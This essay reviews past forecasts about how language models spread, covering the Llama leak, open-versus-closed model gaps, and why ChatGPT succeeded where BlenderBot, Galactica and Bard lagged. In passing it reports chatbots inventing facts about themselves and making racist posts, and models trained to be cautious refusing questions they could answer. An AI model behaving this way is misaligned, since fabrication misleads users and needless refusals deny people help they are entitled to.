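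Cottier's forecast about Google also looks right. Epoch AI's list of recent models shows that Google offers its leading Gemini models through an API and publishes weights for Gemma, a family of smaller models. Counting both forecasts as correct gives an average Brier score of (0.3² + 0.35²)/2, or about 0.11. That is a good score, but the same commercial pressures probably determined both outcomes.

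Meta's Llama is consistent with these forecasts, because Meta was not one of the three leaders. Cottier had also given a 70% chance that, over the next five years, at least one developer would stay within a year of the best language models and want to spread the technology. He named Meta as a candidate. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3, while the 65-billion-parameter version was competitive with Chinchilla and PaLM, which were 11 and 10 months old. Meta was therefore within a year of the best published models, although OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4, which it released less than three weeks later.

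Cottier did not foresee how the public would get Llama. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied, but a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, according to VentureBeat (2023). Cottier had left leaks out of his study because they seemed to have played no part in the spread of earlier models. In November 2022 he had been 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was available for anyone to download, but the Llama leak made one available less than four months later.

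### How far behind are open models now?

Researchers usually express the gap between open models and closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private, as the time since a closed model first matched the best open model's score. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the gap had averaged four months since January on its combined index of benchmarks. It had earlier estimated three months.

*How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions are private. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated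 a gap of four to seven months for hacking and other cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a gap of six to seven months in October 2026.

Open models caught up with OpenAI's slowly at first, then quickly. Llama 2 got 39.9 on a combined score that SemiAnalysis calculated from four benchmarks, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo got 75.7. Open models closed that gap in July 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT's launch. Five months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that roughly matched GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best.

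The companies releasing open models have also changed. Chinese developers now produce most of the leading ones, while Epoch AI lists Meta's 2026 model Muse Spark as available only through a programming interface. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, but not those of GPT-5, which it released two days later and which scored nine points higher on Epoch AI's index. A company's past openness was therefore a poor guide to whether it would later publish the weights of its best model.

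### Why did Google and Meta hold back?

Google was slow to offer a chatbot even though it had already built LaMDA, so a lack of compute or staff cannot explain the delay. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), Google began letting consumers try a limited version of LaMDA through an app in August 2022. Its employees had been proposing for years to add chat to search. But a search engine that gives one answer has less room for ads, and Google might be liable if that answer was harmful or plagiarized.

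After ChatGPT's launch, Google's managers still told employees in December 2022 that releasing LaMDA and similar models too quickly could damage the company's reputation, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* (2022). Two months later, Google announced Bard, which ran on LaMDA.

This is the clearest evidence that competition affected releases, because Google and its underlying model stayed the same while ChatGPT's success became harder to ignore. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, told the newspaper that Google had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. ChatGPT may have given Google that reason by threatening its main business.

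Meta had taken more risks. In November 2022 it launched Galactica, a model for scientific work trained on data that included 48 million papers, and withdrew the public demonstration after three days of criticism. VentureBeat reports that when people later asked why researchers had to fill in a form to use Llama, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, blamed the reaction to Galactica. The bad publicity changed how Meta released Llama but did not stop the release. Even after Llama leaked, Meta allowed most commercial use of Llama 2.

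Microsoft put a modern chatbot into its search engine before Google did, even though it had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, within a day in 2016 after users got it to post racist messages. Microsoft was far behind Google in search, so it had less to lose from a bad answer and more to gain from a new kind of product.

These cases suggest that forecasters should have asked what each company stood to lose by releasing a model and what it stood to lose by waiting. A forecaster who looked only at the model's capability would have thought Google was ready to launch a chatbot well before it did.

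### Similar technology, different results

Once a model was available, its technology was a poor guide to how popular it would be. Seven cases from 2022 and early 2023 show the range:

| Product | Underlying model | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 programming interface | GPT-3.5 | Paid, mainly for developers | Modest sales |
| ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | Free chat website | A million users in five days |
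| BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | OPT-175B | Free chat website | Poor reception |
| Galactica (Meta) | Galactica | Free demonstration | Withdrawn after three days |
| LaMDA app (Google) | LaMDA | Limited trial | Few users until Google launched Bard |
| GitHub Copilot | OpenAI models | Paid tool inside a code editor | A commercial product before ChatGPT |
| Bing chatbot (Microsoft) | GPT-4 | Free, inside a search engine | Google kept its lead in search |

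At least eight factors might explain these results: benchmark scores, price, ease of use, training to follow instructions, existing customers, tolerance for mistakes, competition, and legal or reputational risk. The seven products count against several simple explanations, but they cannot rule out every wrong one, because eight factors can combine in 256 ways even if each is a simple yes or no.

**Benchmark scores** explain little of ChatGPT's success. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, John Schulman of OpenAI told Heaven that ChatGPT barely differed from earlier models on standard benchmarks but was easier to use. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, also thought the technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's. LeCun went further and called it "not particularly innovative", but Carpenter (2023), in *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not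 particularly innovative.’*, considers that an incomplete account.

Meta's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a chatbot built on OPT-175B, a model almost as accurate as GPT-3 on benchmarks. In conversation, though, the chatbot evaded or badly answered everyday questions that GPT-3 answered sensibly, and it invented facts about itself and then contradicted them. These faults gave people good reason to prefer other chatbots, but OPT-175B's benchmark scores did not reveal them.

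**Price** mattered much less to most people than the effort of getting access. Cottier estimated that producing 150 million words with GPT-3 through OpenAI's programming interface cost $4,000, or about 2.7 cents per thousand words. Someone who wanted 10,000 words a month would have paid 27 cents. BLOOM, an open model, could produce the same 150 million words for $240 in compute, but setting it up would have taken a very able computer science graduate about three months. A free service still removes the need to enter payment details, but BlenderBot shows that being free was not enough to make a model widely used.

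**Ease of use** could explain why more people used ChatGPT than the programming interface. Sam Altman later said that people had struggled to build great businesses on GPT-3 but loved talking to it on OpenAI's test page, although it was terrible at chat (Sequoia's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’ for Your Life*). These users were unusually keen, since they had gone to the trouble of signing up, but their behavior was still a better sign of demand than any benchmark.

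Altman also said that the model behind ChatGPT had been available to developers for about ten months, and that he had expected one of them to build a chatbot. But OpenAI's rules had long prohibited most of the interesting uses of chatbots, so OpenAI was partly responsible for the lack of popular ones.

**Training to follow instructions** probably helped too. OpenAI had spent years collecting people's ratings of its models' answers. Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI, said its use rose by more than 30% the first time he applied user feedback to it. This is useful evidence because it compares the same product before and after a change, though he had an incentive to report impressive results.

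Models with similar training did not all become mass-market products. Around the time of ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI also released a GPT-3.5 model trained with human feedback, according to VentureBeat. That model was offered to developers through an API and attracted far less public attention. Comparing the two is the closest available test of how much the product itself mattered, because the models had similar origins and almost the same release date. However, they differed in training as well as access, since OpenAI had trained ChatGPT specifically on dialogue.

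Having **existing customers** did not make BlenderBot popular, even though Meta promoted it to Facebook's users. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 332*, reports that Meta later released about 350,000 conversations from the chatbot's public run. That count may be incomplete, but it is about a third of the number of people who tried ChatGPT in its first five days, and OpenAI had no comparable audience to advertise to.

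Bing had an audience and a better model than ChatGPT's free version, but it did not become the most popular chatbot or cause the collapse of Google that many people had predicted. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that technology commentators began forecasting the end of Google search soon after ChatGPT's launch. Most of these forecasts had no date, but Search Engine Land later titled its account of the period *Why a Google search revolution never happened*. David Ha, a former Google researcher, more carefully predicted that Google would be remembered for training other companies' engineers if it did not start releasing products, which it then did.

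Forecasters who expected Google to collapse underestimated how much people's habits would protect it. Having existing customers therefore seems to help a company keep its position more than it helps make a new product popular. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argued in 2023 that companies with billions of users had a key advantage, when Similarweb was reporting that ChatGPT was losing visitors. The decline did not last, and ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users that November.

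**Tolerance for mistakes** best explains the different fates of Galactica and ChatGPT. Both produced fluent but false statements, and OpenAI warned about this when it launched ChatGPT. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, said that Galactica made things up less often than other models. But people expected to use Galactica to write scientific papers, and they judged it by that standard.

Whether a model is useful for a task can depend more on how much harm its errors do than on how often it makes them. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and each right answer saves ten minutes. If each wrong answer wastes ten minutes, the user saves six minutes per answer on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10). If each wrong answer wastes an hour, as a false claim in a paper easily could, the user loses four minutes per answer on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60).

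Copilot fits this explanation because a programmer can reject a bad suggestion or test the code. It also shows that a language model could find customers without being free or having a chat window. Cottier estimated that using a coding model the size of GPT-3 to make a million programmers 1% to 10% more productive would cost about $2 million in compute, or $2 per programmer. But Copilot served only programmers, so its success is weak evidence of what would appeal to the general public.

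**Legal and reputational risk** could also make a released product worse. LeCun said that BlenderBot was boring because Meta had made it safe, for example by having it change the subject when someone mentioned religion. OpenAI similarly said that training a model to be more cautious makes it refuse questions it could answer correctly. But caution cannot fully explain BlenderBot's reception, since the chatbot also made racist comments and gave poor answers to harmless questions.

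Competition explains the timing of Bard much better than it explains ChatGPT's popularity. ChatGPT's early users had few comparable alternatives, because Google had held LaMDA back and Meta's chatbots had disappointed people.

### What do studies from 2025 and 2026 add?

Ease of use, suitable training and a tolerance for mistakes fit more of these cases than benchmark scores or price do. Later studies of use only partly support this, because none was designed to compare the factors.

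In OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT conversations, people commonly used the chatbot for information and practical guidance. This fits the idea that they wanted a general tool they could talk to. It fits less well with the idea that people used chatbots where they could tolerate mistakes, because chatbots' factual errors were hard to spot in Full Fact's 2026 tests. People may use a chatbot when they think its mistakes would do little harm, even if they are wrong about that.

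Business surveys are consistent with the Copilot case. Firms in Europe and the United States use AI more often in sales and marketing than in production. An employee can read a draft advertisement and discard it, while an error on a production line may be expensive. But language models are better suited to writing advertisements than to running machinery, so capability may also explain the pattern.

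An easy-to-use product gets people to try AI but doesn't necessarily make it part of their routine. Far more American workers use generative AI in their jobs than use it every day. Adoption also differs between large and small firms, which suggests that it still depends partly on having the resources to fit AI into existing work.

Google's recovery gives some support to Myers West's argument about existing customers. Its large audience was of little use before it released a chatbot, but became more valuable once it had competitive models. Google improved its models and added them to its existing products during the same period, so nobody can tell from its growth alone how much each change contributed.
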